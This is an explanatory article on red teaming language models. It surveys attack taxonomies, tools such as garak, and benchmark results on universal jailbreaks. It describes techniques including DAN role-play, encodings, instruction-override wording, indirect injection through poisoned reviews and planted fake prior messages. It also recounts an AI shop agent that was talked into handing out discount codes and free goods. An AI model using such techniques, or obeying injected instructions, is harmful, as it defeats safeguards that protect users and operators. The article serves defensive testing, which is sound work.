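# Systematic red teaming of language models across attack types

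## What red teaming a language model means

Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how it can fail before a real attacker does. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to text, and most attacks on it consist of ordinary words. The red teamer writes inputs that might make the model produce something its developer has prohibited, records which ones worked, and reports them to the people who can fix the model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an emerging standard practice in industry, government and academia, with a place in the European Union's AI Act.

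### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Military maps use the same colours, and a 2017 book review from NDU Press explains red teaming as turning the map around to think like the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government.

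Computer security borrowed the idea, though accounts differ on when. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams in the 1980s. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, dates them to 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against its MULTICS operating system. The disagreement may be only about the name. The *red team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the term in the security sense, as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation and then show the defenders what damage a successful attack does and which defences work.

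For language models, the term has come to have a narrower meaning. In the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues cite, participants interact with a model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. Five practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described the work as finding harmful content before the public does, which is not always a priority when red teaming other kinds of system. The practice spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

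Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly use red teaming to look for flaws in a finished model, when it began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it. The published literature supports this objection. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are part of a conventional engagement. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. Companies may well do more in private than researchers publish.

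### The path of a request

Attackers have no reason to keep to that division of labour. They go for the weakest link, as Sinha and colleagues put it, and a deployed chatbot has many components besides the model that they can attack.

An online shop, for example, might mail a discount code to some of its customers. Its chat assistant needs to recognise the code when one of them types it in, so the owner puts the code in the assistant's instructions, along with a rule never to reveal it. That rule is the *policy*, a stated or implied account of what the system must not do. The *attack goal* is to obtain the code. The *target* is whatever the red teamer tests, which may be the model alone or the complete assistant.

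A customer's message first reaches the shop's software, where an input filter may inspect it. The software then joins the message to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and often to other material, such as a product page or the customer's order history. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and generates a reply. An output filter may check the reply before the customer sees it. If the assistant has tools, such as functions for looking up an order or issuing a refund, the model's output can also trigger one of them, and the result goes back into the model's input for another round.

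A *safeguard* is anything along this path that enforces the policy.

| Point on the path | How a safeguard can stop the attack | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Rejects the message before the model receives it | A request in a wording, language or encoding that the filter does not recognise |
| System prompt | States the rule | Later text that contradicts the rule, if the model follows it |
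| Model | Declines, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests | A request unlike those in the training, such as one for a shop's private code |
| Output filter | Blocks any reply that contains the code | The code with its letters spaced out or in reverse order |
| Tools | Restrict what the assistant can do, or wait for a member of staff to approve | A discount applied to the order without the code ever appearing in the chat |
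| Monitoring | Flags a suspicious run of messages | An attack that succeeds before anyone looks |

What a red teamer can conclude from an attack depends on where it stopped. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, a paper on an open-source testing tool of that name, could not get full results for models from the company Cohere because its interface rejected the toxic prompts that their attack program generated. The deployed system blocked the attack, but the test did not show how the model behind the interface would have replied. A secure system can also contain a vulnerable model. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. For example, the shop's owner could remove the code from the system prompt and let the checkout page verify it, so that no conversation with the assistant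 would reveal it, however badly the model behaved.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two terms cover most attacks on such a system. The first is *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a customer jailbreaks the assistant if she gets it to print the code by claiming to be the owner's colleague.

*Prompt injection* exploits a weakness in how the software assembles the model's input. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) traces many of the vulnerabilities in LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, text that the system should have handled as data works as an instruction. For example, if the shop's assistant summarises delivery notes for the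 warehouse, a customer can write an instruction to the assistant in the delivery note. This is direct injection, since the attacker types the text into the system herself.

In indirect injection, the attacker's instruction reaches the model through a document, a web page or the result of a tool. For example, someone might post a product review containing an instruction to add a discount code to every answer. When the next customer asks about the product, the software fetches the review and the model includes the code in its answer. The customer is not the attacker, so an input filter that checks only her message will miss the attack. The risk is greater with agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, because each tool result they read is another place to hide an instruction, and that instruction can cause an action rather than just text.

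Usage of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" is not settled. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Simon Willison, a software developer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, says that an earlier NIST edition misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. One input can be both, as the delivery note is if it gets the code out. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better refusal training may help against a customer with a persuasive story, but defending against the poisoned review requires some way to stop the model from treating fetched text as a command.

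Attacks also differ in length. A single-turn attack is one input, while a multi-turn attack spans several exchanges and can adapt to the replies. For example, the customer might chat about past promotions, learn what the assistant will discuss, and gradually move towards the code. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with a chatbot. The researchers encouraged 10 to 15 turns per conversation, and the average was 16.4. Testing with isolated prompts misses behaviour that emerges only in conversations of that length.

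Something close to the discount-code case happened in 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model had a system prompt, web search, a messaging channel to customers and control over prices. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused their requests for instructions on producing harmful substances, but they talked it into handing out numerous discount codes. It also gave away some goods for free, including a tungsten cube. It announced a plan to abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic guessed that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. This is an anecdote about one shop and a model that has since been superseded, and nobody counted attempts, but it shows that a model's resistance can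 differ greatly between kinds of request.

### No policy, no failure

Those discounts were a failure because the shop was supposed to make money. In a promotion designed to clear the shelves, they would have been the intended result. Derczynski and colleagues write that, in general, "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They build on the view that an attack involves a conflict between what an application's builder wants and what a user or an outside tool tries to get from it. An attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the builder's intentions to have something to violate.

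Suppose a model writes a vivid page in which a character bleeds to death from a knife wound. That page would be a serious failure in a storytelling app for seven-year-olds. The same model could write the same page in a drafting tool for crime novelists, where it is what the customer wants and a refusal would be the failure.

Taken literally, the principle means that a developer who wrote no rules would have no failures. Derczynski and colleagues do not intend this, and want audit results to help decision-makers write the policy. Majumdar and colleagues would start earlier, by requiring the people behind a project to state, before anyone builds the system, what it must not do. In practice, a red teamer often finds an output that nobody had considered, and the owner only then decides that it is unacceptable and that any repeat counts as a failure.

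Teams that reuse existing attack prompts can also adopt someone else's policy on what counts as harm without noticing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared widely used collections of attack prompts and found that they define harm differently. One goes by which outputs human raters considered harmful, another by whether the model broke its own safety constraints, and a third by a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. None of those categories covers a shop's discount code. Weidinger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each red teamer to break one specific rule from a written content policy.

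A *judge*, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. For the shop, the obvious rule is to search each reply for the discount code, but this misses a reply that spells the code out letter by letter. Derczynski and colleagues warn of the same limit in their keyword detectors, which catch only the known problems they were written for, and they add trained classifiers for qualities such as toxicity. People disagree about whether an attack worked when the policy is open to interpretation. Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale and brought in a third whenever the two ratings were at least two points apart. The shop owner's rule is also open to interpretation, since it does not settle whether confirming the first letter of the code counts as revealing it.

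### Discovery and measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems or track one system over time. Red teaming is a search for failures that nobody has yet listed. Derczynski and colleagues argue that designing a benchmark requires knowing in advance which weaknesses to look for and how to trigger them. Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because developers train their models against published attacks, and a model may resist those without being any harder to attack in a new way.

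From this they conclude that benchmarks are not a productive way to evaluate a system's security, and that treating their tool's results as a benchmark would be pointless. This goes too far, because a red team that never counts anything cannot tell an owner whether last month's repair helped, or which of two models is easier to break. Their own paper includes a table showing how often different models produced toxic replies. Weidinger and colleagues more workably treat red teaming as an adaptive complement to static tests. When red teamers find a new way to get at the discount code, the shop can turn it into a test to run after every update, and the red teamers can move on to something else.

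### Unlimited attacks, limited budgets

Derczynski and colleagues describe the weaknesses of language models as an open class, and nobody can know the full set even for a single model. Anyone who can write can invent a new attack, in any language and at any length, and a model that its developer updates from week to week may respond differently to old attacks.

Adding red teamers does not necessarily widen coverage, because they drift towards what they know and what has worked before. Weidinger and colleagues warn that additional attacks cost money and may test the same weakness again. They sorted nearly 15,000 conversations from several sources into twenty clusters by subject. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21 per cent of an earlier red-teaming collection from Anthropic and about 1 per cent of the conversations from DEF CON. Among conversations that ordinary users had flagged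 for undesired behaviour, 30 per cent concerned advice and recommendations, a subject that accounted for less than 1 per cent of either red-teaming collection. The comparison shows that two large exercises can cover quite different subjects and that both can give little attention to one where users run into trouble. It does not measure how many attacks the exercises missed, because the flagged conversations were not deliberate attacks.

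A red team also can't just reuse the list of attacks that worked on the last system. Derczynski and colleagues had one attack program hold short conversations with seven models and measured how often the replies were toxic. The rate was 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an openly available model, 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5, and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4, the newer model from the same company. All of these models are now old, and with no more than twenty conversations per model, the small differences may be due to chance. But the large differences show how much the outcome of the same attack can depend on the target.

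A red team with two weeks and a fixed budget therefore has to choose which attacks to try. One common-sense approach is to group attacks into types that seem to work for the same reason, try a few of each on the system, and spend the remaining time on the types that work. The risk is that a few unlucky attempts early on can lead the team to drop a type of attack that would have worked.

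## What counts as an attack type

People use "type of attack" to mean what an attacker wants, how they ask for it, or which weakness they exploit. A red team that tries only a few attacks of each type has to keep these meanings separate, because it uses those few to draw conclusions about the attacks it doesn't try.

### Goal, technique and type

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to send her the discount code in Morse. Getting the discount code is her attack goal. Asking for it in Morse is her *technique*, one way of presenting a goal to the target. An *attack type* is a family of techniques that red teamers think work for the same reason. If the Morse request works because the output filter searches only for the discount code in plain text, then asking for the discount code spelled backwards belongs to the same type. Claiming to be the owner's colleague belongs to a different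 type, because it depends on the model accepting a false story.

Any goal can be combined with any technique. The customer could use Morse code to get a staff phone number, or a sad story to get the discount code. The goal and technique are both visible in the transcript. The attack type is harder to establish because it is a hypothesis about how the target works, and one transcript may fit several hypotheses.

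Published lists often mix the three. The testing tool garak includes attack programs called probes. Derczynski and colleagues list probes for malware and ethnic slurs, which are goals, alongside probes for character encodings and "do anything now" (DAN) prompts, which are techniques. A DAN prompt tells the model to play an AI that has no restrictions. A model that passes the malware probe but fails the DAN probe may still produce malware if an attacker uses a DAN prompt to ask for it. Another component of garak separates goals from techniques better. It rewrites the prompts from any probe, for instance by encoding or paraphrasing them, which changes the technique but keeps the goal.

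### Categories from interviews

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) was an early attempt to sort attacks by the thinking behind them. The researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, academics, an artist, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers invited them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, then tagged more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and merged the tags into categories.

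This produced 35 techniques under 12 strategies, in five categories. (One technique, the use of text that marks the end of an input, appears under two strategies.)

| Category | What the attacker does | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the text, or uses wording that affects a model in ways it would not affect a person | Writing in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits; telling the model to ignore earlier instructions |
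| Rhetoric | Tries what might persuade or manipulate a person | Starting with a small request and asking for more each turn; distracting the model with another task |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting with different ethics or physics | An imaginary computer on which any web address works |
| Fictionalizing | Borrows a familiar genre or character | A poem; a forum post; a DAN persona |
| Stratagems | Exploits how chat systems operate | Regenerating the reply; starting a new conversation; asking the model itself for ideas |

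The interviewees named most of the techniques, and the researchers named the strategies, which are groups of techniques. A strategy is close to an attack type, but the researchers formed the groups by comparing descriptions and did not test whether the techniques in a group succeed or fail together.

Some of the groups might not pass that test. Regenerating a reply works because a model's output is partly random, so it can help any technique and reveals no particular weakness. According to the researchers, possible worlds and fictionalizing differ mainly in how much the attacker invents. To treat them as separate types, a red teamer would want to find a model that resists one and fails against the other, and interviews can't show whether such a model exists.

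Inie and colleagues also noted that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. A developer can train a model against a prompt that is circulating online, and attackers then look for a new way to do the same thing. One interviewee noticed that the classic prompt-injection wording did not seem to work at all on an Anthropic model, and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. That particular wording had stopped working, at least on that model, but prompt injection had not died out, since NIST still treated it as a serious problem in its 2025 taxonomy.

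This observation comes from interviews, and the researchers did not measure how long anything lasted. They note that later classifications contain much the same categories as theirs. That shows that people still find the categories useful for describing attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks in those categories still succeed.

### Starting from attacks or from categories

Inie and colleagues collected examples and derived the categories from them. A team can also write the categories first and then attack the target under each heading.

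In a much larger bottom-up study from Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers had short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. The researchers showed them a few example topics but otherwise left the instructions open to encourage creativity. After each message, the workers picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of the conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

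The workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four versions of each:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt
- the same model with fourteen sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version that generated sixteen replies and offered only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
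- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly

The version that picked from sixteen replies was the hardest to attack, apparently because it was often evasive. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other models showed no such trend. The fourteen sample conversations made little difference. These results are now of historical interest, since all of the models were research systems from 2022.

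The researchers sorted the attacks only after collecting them. They used one of the models to turn each transcript into a list of numbers that reflected its content, plotted the transcripts on a map with similar ones close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. They called the clusters attack types, but the ones they describe are mostly goals, such as obtaining personal information (916 attacks), advice on violence, or offensive language. The method probably favours grouping by goal because two requests for someone's home address share many words, even if one is a blunt question and the other is an elaborate ruse.

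Bottom-up sorting also finds only the attacks that people happened to try. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious software, although the models' training data included Python code. Staff at the company had already found in informal tests that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character on request and produce harmful text in that role, but the dataset contained no role-play of this kind.

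A top-down list that included role-play would have filled that gap, but only because somebody had already discovered role-play. Ganguli and colleagues also tried a fixed list, asking reviewers to tag 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The reviewers used "Other" often enough that the researchers concluded no fixed set of tags was likely to be complete. They suggest combining the two approaches. A team with two weeks could work through a list of known types and keep a few days for attacks not on it.

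### Capability, access and mechanism

Researchers who write the categories first still have to choose a basis for them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 129 papers and sorts attacks by the model capability each one exploits. One class relies on a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began, which comes from its initial training on large amounts of writing. Another relies on its later training to follow instructions. A third relies on its ability to apply what it has learned in unfamiliar settings, such as other languages. The last covers attacks that directly change the model's parameters, internal activations or settings.

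Lin and colleagues consider this basis more fundamental than others and think that it extends to models that handle images. It explains why attacks that look unrelated might have a common cause. But nearly every chatbot can continue text, follow instructions and handle several languages, so a red teamer cannot choose which of these capabilities to attack just by knowing that a target has them. The class for direct changes to the model is also an odd fit, since those attacks have the attacker's access in common.

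*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by the access they require. Jailbreaks need only the box where a user types. Direct attacks need the programming interface that software uses to access the model. Infusion attacks plant text in material that the model retrieves, like the poisoned product review. Training-time attacks need access to the training data or the training process, so Verma and colleagues expect them mainly from insiders and states.

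Verma and colleagues describe a test in which researchers got a fictional food-delivery assistant to list its internal functions and then call them with malicious input. They count this as a jailbreak because the attackers only typed messages. If the attackers had tampered with the functions themselves, it would have been a direct attack, even with the same damage. Sorting attacks this way helps a system's owner decide which attackers to worry about and where to put defences. It is less useful to a red teamer who has only a chat window, because most of what she can try falls into one class.

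*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) sorts attacks by mechanism and then examines how each family performed. It takes categories from earlier papers and refines them using observations from a red-teaming exercise, in which 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, including eliciting gender bias and extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. Their attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

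| Family | Conversations | Success rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (corrupting the conversation, for instance by gradual escalation) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
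| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The differences between families are small, and the comparison was not controlled because the students chose their own techniques. Success also depended on the goal. The task of breaking an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt had a success rate of 48 per cent, so any family the students used heavily on that task would look stronger than it was. A fairer test would try every technique on every goal, much like the grid one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described.

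The classifications also place the same technique in different categories. Inie and colleagues put DAN prompts under role-play. Giarrusso and colleagues treat them as a mixture of fiction and conflicting goals, and Verma and colleagues attribute their success to a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Inie and colleagues class gradual escalation as persuasion, while Giarrusso and colleagues call it data poisoning, a term that more often means tampering with a model's training data. None of these classifications is obviously wrong, but a reader who sees that a model resists role-play needs to check what the tester counted as role-play.

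Whether a technique is out of date can also depend on the target. In a 2024 paper, Verma and colleagues reported that developers had patched most of the manual jailbreaks it described, including DAN, in the latest commercial models. But DAN prompts still succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva.

It can be hard to tell which technique an attack used, even with a written classification. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 conversations that contained successful jailbreaks and asked it to name the techniques. On average, it found 22 per cent of the technique families that human annotators had recorded, and 26 per cent when it was given the classification. It was better at noticing that an attack was under way, and the classification raised its detection rate from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. But all 91 conversations contained attacks, so the experiment did not show whether GPT-5 also became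 more likely to flag harmless conversations.

### Attacks that fit badly

A customer might ask the assistant to play a telegraph operator who sends the discount code in Morse. This combines role-play with an encoding, so if the attack works, a red teamer has to decide which type to count it under.

Most of the conversations in Rome posed the same problem. Giarrusso and colleagues gave each conversation as many labels as it needed, so their seven families add up to 2,296 conversations and 311 successes, although there were only 1,364 conversations and 185 successes. One success raised the rate of every family involved, even if a single technique was responsible. For example, in combined attacks, a technique that plants the opening of a compliant answer had a success rate of 31.1 per cent. It worked best with a technique that sets a harmful aim beside a legitimate one. The pair succeeded in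 6 of 20 conversations, or 30 per cent, so there is no sign that the second technique helped.

The simplest remedy is to test each part of the attack separately on the same goal. If the assistant reveals the code just as readily when simply asked for Morse, the telegraph operator role was unnecessary. If neither role-play nor Morse works alone but the combination works repeatedly, it makes sense to treat the combination as its own type and look for other attacks that pair a role with a disguise.

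A technique can also belong to different types on different targets. Two models could produce identical transcripts, revealing the code when a customer asks for a Swahili translation of their instructions, but fail for different reasons. The developers of one model trained it to refuse mostly in English, so it fails to refuse in Swahili. The other model refuses well in both languages, but treats the code as text to translate and overlooks the rule about keeping it secret.

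Two further attacks would distinguish the models. A direct request for the code in Swahili, with no mention of translation, should work only on the model with English refusal training. A request to summarise the instructions in English should work only on the model that fails to apply its rules when given text to process. The type of an attack therefore depends on both the technique and the target. A red team can reuse its list of types on a new target, but it should expect to reclassify some techniques.

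Red teamers can also divide attacks too finely. They could, for example, treat a request for the code in Morse and the same request with "please" added as different types. But if every type holds one prompt, a result for one type predicts nothing about the others, and the team has to try everything. Two of Inie and colleagues' twelve strategies already contain only one technique each. A single type called "jailbreaks" would be too broad, because it would group the telegraph operator with the sad story, and success with one would be a poor guide to the other. A type is useful when the result of one technique in it changes what the team expects from the next.

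### How grouping changes the result

Suppose a red team tries to get the discount code from the shop's assistant using six techniques, 20 times each. The numbers below are invented.

| Technique | Successes out of 20 | Group by style | Group by what it disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a pirate who obeys no rules | 4 | Fiction and verse | Nothing |
| Tell a story in which the owner reads out the code | 4 | Fiction and verse | Nothing |
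| Write a poem whose lines begin with the characters of the code | 16 | Fiction and verse | The answer |
| Answer in Morse | 10 | Codes | The answer |
| Question written in Morse, answer in plain text | 1 | Codes | The question |
| Question with digits in place of some letters, answer in plain text | 1 | Codes | The question |

When the team groups attacks by style, those using fiction and verse succeed in 24 of 60 attempts (40 per cent) and those using codes in 12 of 60 (20 per cent). The assistant seems more vulnerable to creative writing, so the team might spend its second week on stories and characters.

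Grouping the same attempts and results by what each technique disguises gives a success rate of 65 per cent (26 of 40 attempts) for techniques that hide the answer, 20 per cent for those that hide nothing, and 5 per cent for those that hide the question. With this grouping, the weak spot appears to be the output filter, and the team would do better to look for other ways of getting the code past it.

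The tool garak can group one set of results under several published classifications. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice changes both the headline results and where the failures seem to concentrate, and they advise choosing a classification that suits the target. One option is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of security risks that includes both prompt injection, a method of attack, and the disclosure of sensitive information, a possible result. A poisoned review that makes a model leak discount codes fits both headings. Such a list can help a system's owner decide what to fix, but it is less useful to a red teamer deciding what to try next.

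With only six techniques, a team that tries enough groupings after seeing the results will probably find one that puts most of the successes together, whether or not they have a common cause. The team can guard against this by using the grouping to predict how a new technique will perform, then testing it. For example, asking for the code backwards should work about as well as asking for it in Morse if the weakness is in the output filter, but should usually fail if the weakness is creative writing.

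## How red teamers survey many attack types

A *survey* is a first pass over many attack types, with a few attempts at each. It usually follows a grid, such as the one Derczynski and colleagues describe, with attack strategies on one axis and possible vulnerabilities on the other. Citing the interviews by Inie and colleagues, they say that professional red teams in industry work similarly. For the shop's assistant, the rows might be role-play, encodings, persuasion and other attack types, and the columns might be the discount code, staff phone numbers and customers' addresses. The red team tries every pairing and records which ones work.

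The pattern of successes is more useful than the total. If encodings work for every goal, the assistant probably has a general weakness to encodings. If every technique gets a phone number, the owner probably forgot to protect phone numbers. If only one attempt in the grid succeeds, it may reflect a narrow weakness or luck, so the team should repeat it. A full grid also lets the team compare techniques fairly, which the exercise in Rome did not allow.

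### The cost of a full grid

Suppose a team has 20 attack types and 50 goals, and tries each pairing five times because a model's output is partly random. That makes 5,000 attempts. If a person needs two minutes to write, send and judge each one, the survey takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Software can survey many attack types much faster than people can by hand. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a commercial system in which a person describes in ordinary language what to test, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and scores the results. In their demonstration, the system ran 7,727 trials in about three hours.

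Testing combinations takes many more attempts than testing single types. Twenty types make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. With the same goals and repeats, and one technique per type, the pairs need 47,500 attempts and the groups of three need 285,000. With three techniques per type, the pairs alone need 427,500. But a team that leaves out combinations may miss attacks such as asking the model to play a telegraph operator who replies in Morse code.

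### How garak scans a model

The testing tool garak automates much of the grid. Derczynski and colleagues compare it to Nmap, a program that sends data to the machines on a network and works out from their replies which services they run. As they described it in 2024, a garak run has five steps:

1. The user connects garak to the target through a *generator*, which can be any program that takes text and returns text. The target can therefore be a model alone or the shop's complete assistant.
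2. The user chooses the *probes* to run. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts.
3. Optional components called *buffs* rewrite the prompts before they reach the target, for instance by translating them into another language and back. They can also change the model's settings.
4. *Detectors* score the replies.
5. The tool logs every prompt, reply and score, and copies the apparent successes into a separate "hitlog". A summary report lists the probes with the highest success rates first.

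One probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. An attacker could publish malware under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it. The detector looks up each recommended package in a public directory, so it does not need another model to judge the response.

Most probes follow a fixed script, but garak can also generate attacks that react to the target. To build this feature, Derczynski and colleagues used a detector to pick out conversations with toxic model replies from those that Ganguli and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. They used these to train GPT-2, a small older model, to take a target's reply as input and produce the attacker's next message. In short conversations, the resulting attack program drew toxic replies from OPT 6.7B and other models. Its attacks may now be less effective because many developers have used the same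 crowdworker conversations to make their models safer. Users can retrain the attacking model on the hitlog as they find attacks that still work.

Nmap can check all 65,535 ports that a network address has for each of the main protocols, but nobody can try every prompt on a language model. A clean garak report therefore means only that the chosen probes failed, or that the detectors missed the ones that succeeded.

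Derczynski and colleagues say that garak cannot give comprehensive answers about a model's security and should support human assessment. In 2024, its probes were only in English. Its detectors may also need checking against human labels for each new model, since the wording of failures differs between models. Garak does not look for problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls, so it would not find an unprotected page on the shop's website that listed every discount code.

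### Comparing many models

To compare several systems, a team has to use the same attacks, goals and judge on all of them. HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to standardise this. It tests a set of attack methods against a set of models, so a reader can see which attacks work on a given model and which models resist a given attack. Dheekonda and colleagues consider it essential for benchmarking but point out that such suites measure robustness and do not help a red team with the practical work of an assessment.

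A later benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares each system's performance with and without attacks. The AI Security Leaderboard, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, focuses on combinations of techniques.

### Sampling the combinations

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 parts, which they call primitives. They took most of the ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They usually rewrote a technique instead of copying a published prompt, because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely.

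| Kind of part | Number | Role in the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | An invented technical manual with gaps for the model to fill |
| Augmentation | 21 | Makes the model more likely to comply | Invented earlier messages in which it already complied |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the request | An encoding, or text turned into an image |
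| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the first reply | A request for more detail |

Each complete attack has one core strategy and may have several augmentations, one transformation and a follow-up. The researchers allowed only one transformation because models often cannot read text that has gone through several. Even with this limit, more than 100 million attacks are possible.

The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations, at most one in every 100,000 possible. Even a sample this small can be used to estimate the share of all combinations that would succeed. Each part also appears alongside many different others, so researchers can compare the attacks that include it with those that do not. If attacks with a persona succeed more often than attacks without one, across many strategies and encodings, the persona is probably helping. However, a random sample can easily miss rare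 successes. If only one in every 10,000 combinations works, 1,000 draws have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one that does.

Timm and colleagues also tested 500 attacks that one experienced red teamer assembled from the same parts, choosing those that tend to work and leaving out those that seemed weak. They spread both sets of attacks roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies so that the expert could not use all 500 on a few favourites.

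They compared four models: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack goals came from five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 goals. Half were technical requests with no stated intent, and the other half were openly harmful. Trying every attack on every goal and model would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers dropped weak attacks in stages:

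1. They tried all 1,500 attacks on eight goals in each domain. An attack continued in a domain if it succeeded on at least four of them.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals in that domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. They tried the survivors on all 72 goals. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them counted as a *universal jailbreak* for that model and domain.

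The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number. It is unlikely to miss a good attack. An attack that works on three quarters of the goals in a domain has about a 3 per cent chance of failing on more than half of eight randomly chosen goals.

### What the leaderboard shows

The random search found universal jailbreaks for two of the four models, and the expert found many more for the same two.

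| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The totals count attacks that were universal in at least one domain, and do not show how many separate weaknesses a model has. An attack that works in four domains counts once, while two attacks that differ only in their persona count separately. The expert kept reusing the same effective parts, so many of the 385 successes against Grok are probably minor variations on one another. The random result is easier to interpret, and suggests that about 6 per cent of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Grok and about 2 per cent for Gemini.

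The expert's attacks were more likely to work in three or more domains, but the expert and random attacks had similar patterns of success. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the rank correlation between the two sets' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. This is a good argument for starting with random combinations, which can reveal weaknesses without any expert time. But both sets used the same 67 parts, so the expert might still have found new weaknesses with more freedom.

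Results also varied by domain, which a single score for each model would hide. Random search found universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini in every domain except biological weapons, where it found none on either. In biology, the expert's universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in every other domain.

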